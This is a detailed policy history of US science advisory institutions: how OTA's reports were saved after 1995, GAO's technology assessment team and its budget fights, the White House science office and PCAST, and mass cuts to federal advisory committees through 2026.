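When an advice body closes, its documents and method can survive, and so can its capacity to answer new questions if another body takes up the work. OTA's closing team saved nearly all of its documents. Other countries had already borrowed its method, and Congress later rebuilt some of the capacity inside what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). OTA has never reopened, although the law that created it is still in force.

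### Saving the reports

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) closing team had a few months and enough money to copy almost everything. It put all 755 OTA reports on a set of CD-ROMs, according to the agency's last annual report. It gave complete sets to three universities and the Naval Postgraduate School in California, and gave eleven other institutions the reports from 1991 to 1995. The team also arranged for the Government Printing Office, the National Academy of Sciences and Princeton University to host recent reports on their websites.

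Using so many hosts was prudent, because the closure law also disposed of OTA's computers, library and research materials. The survival of files stored only on those computers would have depended on whoever received them. By 2008 Princeton had put all the official publications online. The Federation of American Scientists then added previously unreleased memoranda and other documents. These may be especially useful to anyone trying to copy OTA, since a finished report seldom shows how its authors settled their disagreements.

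The 61 studies from the final year are an incomplete record of the office's work that year. Staff narrowed some reports to meet the deadline and dropped some projects altogether, and the count of 61 excludes the dropped projects.

### Who still used the reports

There is much less evidence that people kept using the reports, and most of the figures come from before the closure. The Government Printing Office sold 48,000 copies of OTA reports in 1980, and commercial publishers reprinted at least 65 titles. In 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, OTA reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety. An accident can evidently make an old assessment useful again, but OTA's own staff remembered this report and brought it back to Congress, and nobody had that job after 1995.

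Later testimony that OTA's reports remained useful comes mainly from the office's supporters. Representative Rush Holt said in 2006 that many of them were "still useful today", according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2008 Henry Kelly of the Federation of American Scientists said the same of numerous reports on transportation, energy, health care and information technology. Holt was campaigning to revive the office, Kelly was announcing an archive of its papers, and neither offered citation counts or download figures.

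In at least one clear case, an OTA report was cited decades later. In 2020 the Research Service quoted an August 1974 OTA study of national materials policy, but it used only the study's description of OTA's mandate and none of its findings about materials. A proper citation count would have to separate works that use OTA's findings from histories of OTA, many of which were prompted by the office's closure.

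### Offices modeled on OTA abroad

The day before OTA closed, Representative Amo Houghton told the House that Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Community had "copied or adapted the OTA style". He listed seven more places, including Japan, Mexico and Switzerland, where people were forming or discussing similar bodies. About a third of the world's countries had sent representatives to see how OTA worked.

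Houghton was one of OTA's main defenders, and "copied or adapted" could mean anything from close imitation to borrowing a general idea. Britain's parliamentary office did not adopt OTA's practice of comparing policy options. Still, the list is reasonable evidence that OTA had influence outside the United States before Congress closed it. Those offices answered to their own parliaments, so they survived OTA's closure, though Denmark later closed its office for other reasons.

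Some European offices also changed the method by developing participatory technology assessment, in which members of the public study a technology and then give their considered judgment of it. In a Wilson Center report that the Research Service quotes, Richard Sclove recommended that any new American office adopt this approach. He argued that OTA had sometimes made policy analysis look more objective than it can be, because analysts make value judgments when they decide which effects of a technology to examine. One former OTA staff member called the related complaint that the office had excluded the public "outrageous", while another, Fred Wood, conceded that consulting organized groups took time and could still leave some people unrepresented.

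### How GAO took up technology assessment

In 1995 OTA's opponents said that the Congressional Research Service or GAO could do any of its work that Congress still needed. The Research Service became less suited to this in 1999, when it moved many of its science analysts into units covering subjects such as energy, health and defense, and kept a smaller group for science policy as a whole. Peter Blair, the former OTA assistant director, wrote in *Congress's Own Think Tank* that the reorganization caused a "significant dilution" of the Service's ability to cover science and technology policy. The Service's managers believed it improved their advice. Both views could be correct, since an engineer who works beside energy analysts may be more helpful on an energy bill but have no time for an eighteen-month study. Blair also thought it had never been realistic to expect the Research Service to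 replace OTA.

GAO began with a small pilot in 2001, when Congress told it to spend up to $500,000 on one technology assessment. Three senators asked for a study of border-control technology, and after consulting congressional staff GAO chose biometrics, the identification of people by physical traits. It followed its usual audit procedures and had the National Academies convene two meetings, where 35 outside experts gave advice. The report came out in November 2002, seven years after OTA closed.

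Congress liked the results but would not pay for much more. In 2004 the House rejected an amendment that would have given GAO $30 million for a technology assessment center. Bills to give GAO $2 million a year for the work never got out of committee. Senate appropriators told GAO to limit itself to assessments that had the support of leaders in both chambers. GAO published no assessments between April 2005 and July 2010, even though Congress provided $2.5 million for the work in fiscal year 2008. It also published none between September 2011 and July 2015.

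By the end of 2019 GAO had published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year. OTA, once established, had 30 to 60 projects in progress and published up to 55 reports a year, although many were background papers and other shorter documents. Congress therefore had an agency that could assess technology, but for most of this period it could get very few assessments.

The larger change came in 2019, when GAO, at Congress's urging, created a separate science and technology team. It started with 49 people, and GAO planned to expand it to between 100 and 140. The team had 129 staff by July 2022, according to GAO (2022). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for that year.

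The team's output also grew. By March 2025 the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page briefings called Spotlights, and in 2024 it answered more than 90 requests for technical advice. According to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), GAO reported in September 2025 that it had produced close to 40 assessments since 2019. The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network now includes GAO's account of this work in its project database, so an American agency is again listed with the offices that OTA helped to inspire.

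With the projected 175 people, GAO's team would be roughly as large as OTA, which had 143 full-time employees when it closed and closer to 200 people by broader counts. But only some of GAO's team assess technologies. The team also audits federal research programs and writes guides to estimating the cost of large projects, and fifteen of its staff work in a laboratory that develops data tools. It had 42 PhDs in 2025, about a quarter of the projected staff, whereas more than half of OTA's professional staff had doctorates.

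### Differences between the two processes

Most OTA studies began with a committee request, and a board of legislators from both parties had to approve them. GAO often starts technology assessments on its own initiative and addresses the finished reports to committees that have shown an interest. Its 2023 assessment of fusion energy, for example, was addressed to four committees and eight members. GAO can therefore more freely examine a project that powerful committee chairs would prefer to leave alone, which was difficult for OTA, but a committee may feel less obliged to read a study it didn't request.

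OTA had a board of legislators from both parties, who spoke and voted for the office when Congress threatened it. GAO's science team has no group of legislators with the same personal stake in its work, although GAO as a whole has many more clients than OTA did.

In other respects, GAO has moved closer to OTA or improved on it. The American Action Forum, a policy group, had complained that GAO's reports contained few policy options. GAO wrote in 2022 that most of its technology assessments now included them, and a 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine offered eleven. GAO has also addressed slowness, one of the main complaints against OTA. It produces its Spotlights in about three months and can answer some questions from members within a day.

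Some critics doubt that an audit agency can assess technology well. Auditors usually check whether a program has met a known standard, while technology assessment requires analysts to consider effects that have not happened yet and values on which people disagree. In 2019 two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, questioned whether GAO's culture could adapt to ethical questions and the search for distant problems. GAO has since begun a series of papers on emerging technologies, the first of which covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The series is a direct response to the concern about distant problems, but it is harder to tell how far GAO has changed its approach to values.

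### The attempt to cut GAO by half

In June 2025 House Republicans proposed to give GAO $415.4 million for fiscal year 2026, $396.5 million less than it had, according to Bloomberg Government's *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure* (2025). GAO's head, Gene Dodaro, warned House appropriators that the agency would lose 63 percent of its staff. He wrote that GAO would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and curtail its investment in science and technology.

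The White House had targeted GAO because the agency was investigating whether the administration had unlawfully withheld money that Congress had approved, a dispute that Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) describes. The cut therefore had little to do with technology assessment. Congress had placed that work in a larger and better-connected agency, but the science team could now lose its money because of a quarrel over federal spending.

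In 2025 the better connections mattered more. Senate appropriators voted to keep GAO's funding at $811.9 million (Roll Call, *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts*, 2025). The committee approved the bill 26 to 1, and the full Senate passed it 81 to 15 (Washington Examiner, *Senate appropriators reject House cuts to congressional funding for Capitol Hill operations*). These votes were on the whole bill, so they do not measure support for GAO alone. The final law, enacted in November 2025, kept GAO's funding at that amount.

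GAO still shrank. A flat budget did not cover rising pay and benefit costs, and GAO offered early retirement and buyouts to encourage people to leave. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports the loss of almost 200 employees. In April 2026 GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, requested funding for 3,210 employees in fiscal year 2027, about 10 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) gives no figure for the science team, which may well have fewer than the 175 people GAO projected for 2025.

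The next budget round began much like the last one. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $611.9 million for GAO, a cut of $200 million. The bill also barred GAO from suing the administration over withheld money without Congress's prior agreement. In August the Senate advanced a stopgap that would hold GAO's funding steady through December 11, according to Legis1 (2026). Heckman (2026) reported on September 1, in *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*, that the House had passed a stopgap too. By November a bill to fund Congress and its agencies would have given GAO nearly 6 percent more than in 2026, according to Heller (2026) in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*.

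### Why the surviving law has not revived OTA

Congress could probably reopen OTA just by funding it. Congressional leaders would then appoint a new board, the board would choose a director, and the director would hire analysts and find office space. The 1996 spending law refers to the office's "abolition", so the Research Service suggests that Congress might also confirm that it wants the original act to apply. In 2009, Congress used a small appropriation to revive the Administrative Conference, another body it had defunded in 1995.

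Holt, a Democrat and physicist, introduced bills in 2001 and 2003 to authorize $20 million a year for OTA. The bills had 87 and 65 cosponsors, but neither got past a House subcommittee. From 2011 to 2018, Holt and then Mark Takano, a California Democrat, offered five amendments to spending bills. The House rejected them all, including one in 2016 by 179 to 223. Each amendment would have taken money from accounts for congressional buildings or their administration. OTA's supporters had faced the same problem in 1995, when their rescue plan required taking money from the Library of Congress.

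At least four of the amendments would have provided only $2.5 million. OTA's last full budget was equivalent to $33.4 million in 2018 dollars, so the new office would have been tiny at first. A small request is easier to defend, but the office might have produced too little in its first years to justify more funding.

Supporters came closest to reviving OTA in 2019, when the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to restart it. The Congressional Research Service's summary describes this money as part of a "House-passed" bill, but its detailed legislative history records only the committee's approval. The final spending law did not include the money.

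That September, Takano and Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced bills to rename the office and change how it worked. The bills would have let any member of Congress request a study and let staff give briefings without waiting for the board's review. These changes addressed several of the 1995 complaints, but support shrank. Takano's bill had 51 cosponsors in 2019, including one Republican. Later versions had 31 and then 11, all Democrats, according to Duffany.

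GAO's growth made it harder to argue for reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a separate science-advice agency. The National Academy of Public Administration, an independent organization chartered by Congress, published the study in October 2019. The study found that Congress needed more expertise and that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. It recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service, and creating a small office under a congressional science adviser to help committees recruit experts and use the advice they received.

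The academy did not evaluate reopening OTA, because it believed Congress had already chosen GAO for the job. Michael McCord, a member of the study panel, told Congress that reopening the office would not be a terrible idea, but he doubted that Congress would sustain it after declining to revive it for 25 years. His judgment about the politics was sensible, but it left open whether a separate office would do the work better. In 2025 GAO reported that it had "substantially closed" the gaps the academy had found. This is GAO's assessment of its own work, but it gives legislators who oppose a new office a reasonable argument.

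Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute, who co-wrote a plan for a new office, disagrees. He told Duffany that technology assessment in Congress was in a poor state and needed an independent body with its own budget line. The threat to GAO in 2025 supports part of this argument, because a separate office would have stayed out of GAO's dispute with the White House. But having its own budget line made OTA easy to remove in 1995.

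In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked appropriators for $6 million to restart OTA in fiscal year 2026. The request failed. Takano and Representative Bill Foster planned to reintroduce their bill, but Tillis's staff said the senator did not intend to sponsor it. When the House Appropriations Committee debated the 2027 bill in May 2026, it considered eighteen amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). None concerned OTA. One that would have given GAO more money failed by 27 votes to 33.

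## The White House science office: abolished in 1973, restored by law in 1976, resized since

Congress has never reopened the Office of Technology Assessment, but it did restore the president's science office. In 1973 Richard Nixon abolished the Office of Science and Technology (OST), the president's science staff, and emptied the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a panel of outside scientists. Congress created OST's successor, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), in 1976. OSTP has existed ever since, although its size and influence have varied a great deal.

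### How Nixon closed the office

Both bodies grew out of the alarm over Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. A month later President Eisenhower moved an existing panel of scientists into the White House as PSAC and made its chairman, James Killian, his full-time science adviser. In 1962 President Kennedy gave the adviser a permanent office, OST, by transferring powers from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research.

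Kennedy did this through a reorganization plan, a proposal from the president to rearrange the executive branch. Under the law of the time, a plan took effect unless either chamber of Congress voted against it within 60 days, so people who wanted to save an office had to win a vote in at least one chamber.

Nixon used the same procedure to reverse Kennedy's reorganization. The United States Code's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* (1973) reproduces the plan and the message Nixon sent with it on January 26. The plan abolished OST from July 1 and returned its functions to NSF's director, H. Guyford Stever, whom Nixon also intended to name science adviser. A House subcommittee held a hearing in February, and neither chamber blocked the plan.

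In his message, Nixon presented the change as part of a sharp reduction in the president's staff. The same plan closed the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council. Nixon gave much the same reason for all three closures, saying that each office had done its work so well that ordinary departments could take over. He expected closing OST and the space council to save more than $2 million a year.

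OST's staff had better prospects than the Office of Technology Assessment's staff did in 1995, because the plan let the budget director move people, records and unspent money to NSF along with the functions. But the new adviser worked outside the White House and ran NSF, whose budget was something a president might want independent advice about. Nixon also narrowed the job: he planned to rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on military technology, with occasional independent studies through the National Security Council.

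Nixon did not need a reorganization plan to end PSAC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019), its members had offered their resignations as a formality, and Nixon accepted them and appointed no replacements. A White House background paper in the Ford Library states that PSAC "was abolished", which describes the result more accurately than how it happened.

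### Did public dissent cause the closure?

A common explanation is that Nixon abolished the office to punish scientists who had publicly opposed him on missile defense and a planned supersonic airliner.

The missile-defense dispute began long before Nixon took office. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) recounts that PSAC privately advised Eisenhower against deploying a missile-defense system, and that Kennedy's science advisers persuaded him not to deploy one either. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought President Johnson together with the past and present presidential science advisers and Pentagon research directors. All of them opposed deployment except John Foster, the serving research director. Johnson approved a limited system anyway. McNamara then cited the scientists' opposition to a larger system but did not mention that all but Foster had opposed the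 limited one too.

Some of the advisers took their case to the public. In March 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published an article on missile defense in Scientific American. Garwin describes it in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* as a public summary of work they had done on PSAC panels. A year later Bethe, Killian and two other former advisers testified against Johnson's system before a Senate subcommittee. On March 14, 1969, Nixon announced a modified version of the system, called Safeguard.

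That same month Garwin, by then a PSAC member, completed a report for Nixon on the supersonic transport, which the White House refused to release. In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote that it would be unfortunate to give the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the plane. Primack and von Hippel conclude that DuBridge meant to mislead Henry Reuss, a congressman who was pressing for the report. Two environmentalists sued over the report with the American Civil Liberties Union's support. Garwin testified to Congress about the plane, and Congress stopped funding it in 1971.

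Nixon thus had reasons to resent some of his scientists, and two of the 1973 changes fit resentment as a motive. He left PSAC empty when he could have replaced its members with more agreeable ones. He also took most advice on weapons, the subject of the longest quarrel, away from the science adviser.

Other evidence weighs against the explanation that Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and the Office of Science and Technology (OST) because of scientists' dissent. The best-known witnesses against missile defense in March 1969 were former advisers, so closing an office they had already left could not silence them. Scientists still on PSAC mostly objected in private, and one member, Gordon MacDonald, testified in favor of a very limited version of Safeguard on certain conditions. The head of OST had defended the president over the Garwin report. Nixon also kept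 both bodies for almost four years after the disputes of March 1969, and appointed a new science adviser, Edward David, in 1970.

Dissent therefore explains the end of PSAC better than the end of OST. It probably made Nixon less willing to keep a science staff close to him, but the plan also removed two offices that had no part in these quarrels. Primack and von Hippel suggest that a gradual loss of influence was another cause. They argue that the scientists' power in weapons policy depended on the fear that followed Sputnik, and they date its end to 1967, when the United States was clearly ahead. By that account, Nixon closed an office that had already lost much of its value to a president. Nixon did not mention dissent in his formal message to Congress, but a president would hardly complain there about disloyal advisers, so better evidence of his motives would have to come from private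 memoranda or recordings.

### What the 1976 act fixed and left open

President Ford could have recreated a science office by executive order but chose legislation instead. He signed the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act on May 11, 1976. The act established OSTP inside the Executive Office of the President and repealed the part of Nixon's plan that had moved OST's functions to NSF. Stever, who had been science adviser throughout the three years without an office, became OSTP's first director.

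The act requires a director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The director's duties include advising the president on science in areas such as the economy, health and national security, and helping the budget office review research spending across the government. The president may also appoint up to four associate directors with the Senate's consent.

The act leaves the number of staff to the president and to annual appropriations. In fiscal year 2012, Congress cut OSTP's funding by 32 percent without amending the act. The president also decides how many associate directors to nominate. Clinton and Obama each filled four of these posts, George W. Bush filled two, and Trump filled one in his first term. Under Biden, all the posts were vacant in February 2023, although the office was very large at the time.

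The act's main limit is that it cannot make a president listen to the director. Some presidents have given the director a second title, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a White House rank that often brings better access. The Senate has no say in that appointment, and Congress cannot require it. A president may also give the title to someone other than the director, although none had done so by 2019. Some specialists argue that Cabinet rank would give science more weight in decisions, while others think the adviser's personal relationship with the president matters more.

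President Carter soon changed even the fixed parts of the act. His 1977 reorganization plan transferred some of OSTP's functions to NSF and abolished three advisory and coordinating bodies that the 1976 act had created (Federal Register, 1977). He later re-established two of them by executive order. The plan was part of a wider effort to eliminate seven of the seventeen units in the Executive Office, as Carter explained in *Executive Office of the President Message to the Congress Transmitting Reorganization Plan* (1977). OSTP survived, but Nixon had also used a reorganization plan, and Carter could presumably have proposed to abolish OSTP in his. Congress let the president's power to submit such plans lapse in 1984, which made the act considerably harder to undo.

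### Staff, vacancies and rank since Carter

Some counts of OSTP's staff include only the full-time-equivalent posts it pays for from its own appropriation, while others include everyone who works there, even people on other organizations' payrolls. Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, reports that the number of posts OSTP funds itself peaked at 36 in the mid-1990s and reached a low of 19 in 2018. The full headcount is often two or three times as large, so comparing one kind of count with the other can suggest a cut or an expansion that never happened.

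The steepest well-documented fall in staffing came after January 2017. An encyclopedia article, *Office of Science and Technology Policy*, reports a drop from 135 people to 45, which must refer to total staff. The starting figure may be a little high for the end of Obama's term. OSTP told the Congressional Research Service that it then had about 70 people on temporary assignments and fellowships, roughly two-thirds of its staff, which implies a total nearer 105. Even starting from 105, the office lost more than half its people.

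The office also had no director. By August 2017 Trump had named neither a director nor a science assistant, according to the Congressional Research Service. He nominated Kelvin Droegemeier, an atmospheric scientist, in August 2018, and the Senate confirmed him on January 2, 2019. The vacancy lasted slightly less than two years from Trump's inauguration to the Senate vote, though the encyclopedia article gives it as more than two. It was the longest in the office's history. The staff had begun to recover by the time of the vote, and reached 58 in April 2019 and 71 in February 2020.

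The office grew quickly under Biden. Its appropriation rose from $5 million in fiscal year 2021 to almost $8 million in 2023, and a staff list from October 2022 has 136 names. Biden was also the first president to put the science adviser in the Cabinet, but the post was vacant again for about seven months after Eric Lander resigned in February 2022.

Trump's second administration has kept the appropriation at the 2023 level but has paid for fewer people. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists 24 OSTP-funded posts for fiscal year 2025 and an estimated 33 for 2026. Biden's 2023 budget requested 46 posts for the same amount of money. The director, Michael Kratsios, took office much earlier in the term than Droegemeier did, and is also an assistant to the president. He was still director in November 2026, when Donovan's *What's Really Behind the Science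 Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (2026) criticized his views on research funding.

A dash in the table means that no comparable staff figure is available. The vacancy entries for years before 2017 come from a list of directors by year, which does not show gaps of a few months.

| Administration | Staff | Vacancies in the director's post | Director's rank | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1977–1981 | — | None shown | Science and technology adviser | Congressional Research Service |
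| Reagan, 1981–1989 | — | Change of director, 1985–86 | Science adviser | Congressional Research Service |
| George H. W. Bush, 1989–1993 | — | None shown | Assistant to the president | Congressional Research Service |
| Clinton, 1993–2001 | Peak of 36 OSTP-funded posts; about 60 detailees and fellows near the end | None shown | Assistant to the president | Congressional Research Service; Blevins |
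| George W. Bush, 2001–2009 | 30 to 40 detailees a year; detailees and fellows about half of the total | None shown | Science adviser | Congressional Research Service |
| Obama, 2009–2017 | Temporary assignees and fellows: about 30 at the start, 70 at the end | None shown | Assistant to the president | Congressional Research Service |
| Trump, 2017–2021 | 19 OSTP-funded posts in 2018; 58 people in April 2019; 71 in February 2020 | January 2017 to January 2019 | Science adviser | Congressional Research Service; Blevins; *Office of Science and Technology Policy* |
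| Biden, 2021–2025 | 136 people in October 2022 | January to May 2021; February to September 2022 | Assistant to the president and Cabinet member | Blevins; *Office of Science and Technology Policy* |
| Trump, 2025 to December 2026 | 24 OSTP-funded posts in fiscal 2025; estimated 33 in fiscal 2026 | January to March 2025 | Assistant to the president | House Science Committee; Donovan |

### Staff on other payrolls

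OSTP could shrink so fast after 2016 because most of its people were not its own employees. Three groups work there on temporary terms:

- Detailees are civil servants on loan from other agencies, which continue to pay them.
- People on Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments come from universities, state governments and similar employers. OSTP, the home employer or both may pay them.
- Fellows are scientists, often with recent doctorates, who usually come for a year. Scientific societies and foundations often pay their salaries.

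These groups made up 33 of the 58 people at OSTP in April 2019 and 43 of the 71 in February 2020. The share was probably higher in late 2022, when the office had 136 people and only 33 to 46 posts of its own.

A president can thus enlarge the science office without asking Congress for much more money. But the office can lose borrowed staff and fellows just as easily, even if Congress cuts nothing, when agencies recall their employees or fellowships run out and nobody arranges replacements. OSTP's $5.5 million appropriation for fiscal year 2019 was well within the range of the Obama years, so budget figures alone would barely show what had happened to the staff.

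The arrangement has some advantages for staff. A detailee whose assignment ends still has a permanent job, unlike the analysts who lost theirs when the Office of Technology Assessment closed. Fellows have no such protection, but they know from the start that the post is temporary. The office loses more than they do, because people who leave after a year or two take their knowledge of past decisions with them. Some science-policy groups have therefore asked for more career staff.

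Part of OSTP's analytical support was steadier. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research center that Congress created, has about 40 full-time employees and gets its funding through NSF. It received $4.74 million in fiscal year 2018, when OSTP's payroll was at its smallest, and the same amount in 2022.

The 1976 act gave the office some protection in 2017 and 2018. OSTP kept its legal duties, an appropriation and a small core of career staff while it had no director, so Biden could expand it in 2021 without a new law. But the act did not determine how many people worked there or whether the president wanted their advice. Its protective effect is also hard to measure, because a president who ignores an office has little reason to spend effort closing it.

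### The president's outside council

No law created a lasting replacement for PSAC. The 1976 act established a presidential committee on science and technology, but Carter abolished it. In 1982, Reagan's science adviser set up a council that reported to the adviser rather than to the president. Today's council, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), dates from a 1990 executive order by George H. W. Bush, and every president since has continued it or set up a new version.

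PCAST's access to the president has varied even more visibly than OSTP's. George H. W. Bush held its first meeting at Camp David, the presidential retreat, and took part in others. Clinton and George W. Bush met its leaders or members only occasionally and briefly, while Obama met its co-chairs several times. PCAST published 18 reports under George W. Bush and 36 under Obama.

During Trump's first term, an executive order kept the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in existence, but it still had no members in May 2019. PCAST also serves as two advisory panels that Congress created by statute, one on information technology and one on nanotechnology. The panels' legal duties remained in force while nobody was appointed to carry them out.

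In his second term, Trump restarted PCAST by an order in early 2025 but named no members until March 2026. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all of the first 13 were current or former chief executives, mostly of technology companies, and only one was a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 people who served came from universities. According to Scientific American, 19 of the 28 members of Biden's council, not counting its chairs, were academic researchers. The new council can have up to 24 members, so later appointments may change the balance. Its first members know a great deal about building and financing technology, but several run companies with a direct stake in the policies they advise on.

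## Mass terminations of US federal advisory committees

The president's outside council is one of about a thousand federal advisory committees. They cover subjects from vaccines to table grapes, and around 70,000 people serve on them in a typical year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act*. Presidents of both parties have ordered large cuts to the number of committees. The government has counted its committees since the 1970s, so these cuts can be compared with the total at the time.

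### What the 1972 act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally applies when the president or an agency sets up or controls an advisory group with at least one member from outside the federal government. Congress passed it in 1972, after complaints that committees had multiplied and that the public could not see what they did. Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)* (2024) that a committee cannot meet until its agency files a charter setting out the committee's mission and duties. The agency must refile the charter every two years or the committee stops work. Meetings are normally open to the public, and a federal official must call each one, approve the agenda and attend.

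A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's tasks. Congress or the president considers balance when writing a statute or presidential order that requires a committee. For other committees, the agency submits a plan for achieving balance. Agency heads choose the members unless a statute or presidential order gives that power to someone else.

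Who can end a committee depends largely on who created it, as with other advice bodies. Statutes required 58 percent of the 1,021 committees that agencies reported in fiscal year 2023, and presidential directives required another 3 percent. The rest were discretionary, meaning an agency created them on its own authority or under a law that allowed but did not require them. An agency can close a discretionary committee or let its charter lapse, but only Congress can abolish one that a statute requires to exist indefinitely.

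Even so, an administration can stop such a committee from working by leaving it without an approved charter. The General Services Administration, which oversees the system, then classifies the committee as "administratively inactive", and it cannot conduct business and exists only in law, like the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Carter's review of 1977

President Carter ordered a review of all advisory committees a month after taking office. He wrote in *Memorandum for Heads of Executive Departments and Agencies* (1977) that many had "outlived their usefulness" or did not give balanced advice. By August, agencies had reviewed 1,189 committees and agreed to reduce the number by 480, according to his *Memorandum for the Heads of Executive Departments and Agencies*.

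The actual reduction was smaller. Carter's *Announcement of Federal Advisory Committee Reductions* (1978) put the total at 875 at the end of 1977, down 284 in a year. Agencies had closed about 235 committees on the elimination list, ended 92 others that had finished their work or proved unnecessary, and merged 111 into 30. This removed about 408 committees, so the government must have created roughly 120 new ones that year. Carter's *Federal Advisory Committees Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report* (1979) put the total at 816 at the end of 1978, which was 343 fewer than at the start of 1977.

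Mergers made up a good part of the reduction, and Carter planned more. The Commission on Civil Rights' 51 state committees would become ten, and the Small Business Administration's 63 district committees would also become ten. These mergers alone would reduce the count by 94, even if many of the same people kept giving the same kind of advice.

### Clinton's order of 1993

In February 1993 President Clinton told agencies to end at least a third of their discretionary committees by the end of the fiscal year in September. Only 28 of 64 departments and agencies did so on time, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (Stevens 1997), testimony for the General Accounting Office. By fiscal year 1996 the number of discretionary committees had fallen from 833 to 530, or 36 percent, and the total number of committees had fallen from 1,305 to 1,000, or 23 percent. The Congressional Research Service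 later wrote that the overall number had dropped by a third, but that is true only of the discretionary committees.

The amount of advice probably fell much less than the number of committees, if it fell at all. Total membership rose by 4 percent, the average committee grew from 22 members to 30, and committees held 14 percent more meetings. Stevens suggests that mergers partly explain this, since agencies had recommended merging 196 committees. Spending fell by only 4 percent after inflation, so the order saved little money.

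The cut in discretionary committees, those not required by statute, lasted. There were 469 in 2011, 41 percent fewer than in 1993, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. But Congress required more committees by law. Their number rose from 444 in 1993 to 542 in 2017 and about 590 in 2023, which brought the total back to around 1,000. These committees made up 58 percent of the total in 2023, up from 34 percent in 1993.

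### Trump's order of 2019

In June 2019 President Trump issued a similar order, again asking for a one-third cut by the end of September. White House officials said there were too many unaccountable committees and that they slowed regulation. The order exempted panels that review grant applications and committees at independent regulatory agencies. Using 2017 figures, the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order to Reduce the Number of Federal Advisory Committees* estimated that the order could affect up to 433 of 1,019 committees and would require agencies to end at least 144.

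Thomas (2019), in *Trump Order Requires Science Agencies to Cull Advisory Panels*, reported that agencies could ask the White House budget office for waivers and could count committees they had closed since Trump took office toward the required cuts. Once the government had 350 committees of the kinds the order covered, an agency also needed a waiver to create another.

It is unclear how many committees the order ended. Eos (2019) reported that several environmental and earth-science panels had closed, along with a committee that advised the National Institute of Standards and Technology on electricity grids. GAO counted nearly 960 committees in fiscal year 2019, about 60 fewer than in 2017. But the annual totals generally include every committee that existed at any time during the year, so a committee that closed just before the September deadline probably still appears in the 2019 figure.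 President Biden revoked the order when he took office, and by 2023 the total was slightly above its 2017 level.

Some committees had already stopped meeting before the order. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that four of the five committees advising the Occupational Safety and Health Administration did not meet in 2017.

### The terminations of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, Trump ordered the closure of several committees, including one on long COVID, and told White House assistants to identify others that were unnecessary. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice* counted about 160 closures in the government's committee database for the fiscal year to September 2025, or 15 percent of all committees. Six of those closures came under Biden.

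Since 1997 the federal government had closed an average of 39 advisory committees a year and created 47. In 2025 it closed four times that many, and by the autumn the Trump administration had created only six.

The White House said the committees it closed were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective", according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026). A spokesman also argued that the government's many committees had done little to inform policy during the COVID-19 pandemic. Carrie Wolinetz, who ran several panels as head of science policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), thinks regular reviews are sensible because some committees become "vestiges". But she objects to the scale of the closures and to the loss of a public forum where outsiders can question an agency's plans.

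The agencies' recommendations are the best evidence against the White House's explanation. Bloomberg Government found that the responsible agency had advised against closure in almost a third of the cases. The Transportation Department wanted to keep a panel on the danger of lithium batteries aboard aircraft. The State Department said nothing could replace its 58-year-old council on American schools overseas. Agencies pay for their committees and use their advice, though they may also defend them out of habit. The White House did not explain who had overruled the agencies or why.

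Cost is a weak explanation in at least some cases. James Benson, a grape company's sales director who sat on a fruit and vegetable committee, said the Department of Agriculture first told him it was ending every committee not required by law, and later cited its finances. The committee had spent $81,000 in the previous year, mostly on travel, and was willing to meet online. Other closures had more to do with a committee's subject. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's plan for a second Trump term, had attacked two panels on race at the Treasury and the Census Bureau, and the administration closed both.

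### Closed, merged or idle

Counts of the closures vary, probably because the sources define a science committee differently. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 150 at science agencies in 2025, while an analysis by the journal Nature, reprinted in Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, found more than 100. The counts are nearly the same for the Department of Health and Human Services, which had the most closures. Nature's analysis found 77 there, and *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, gives 75.

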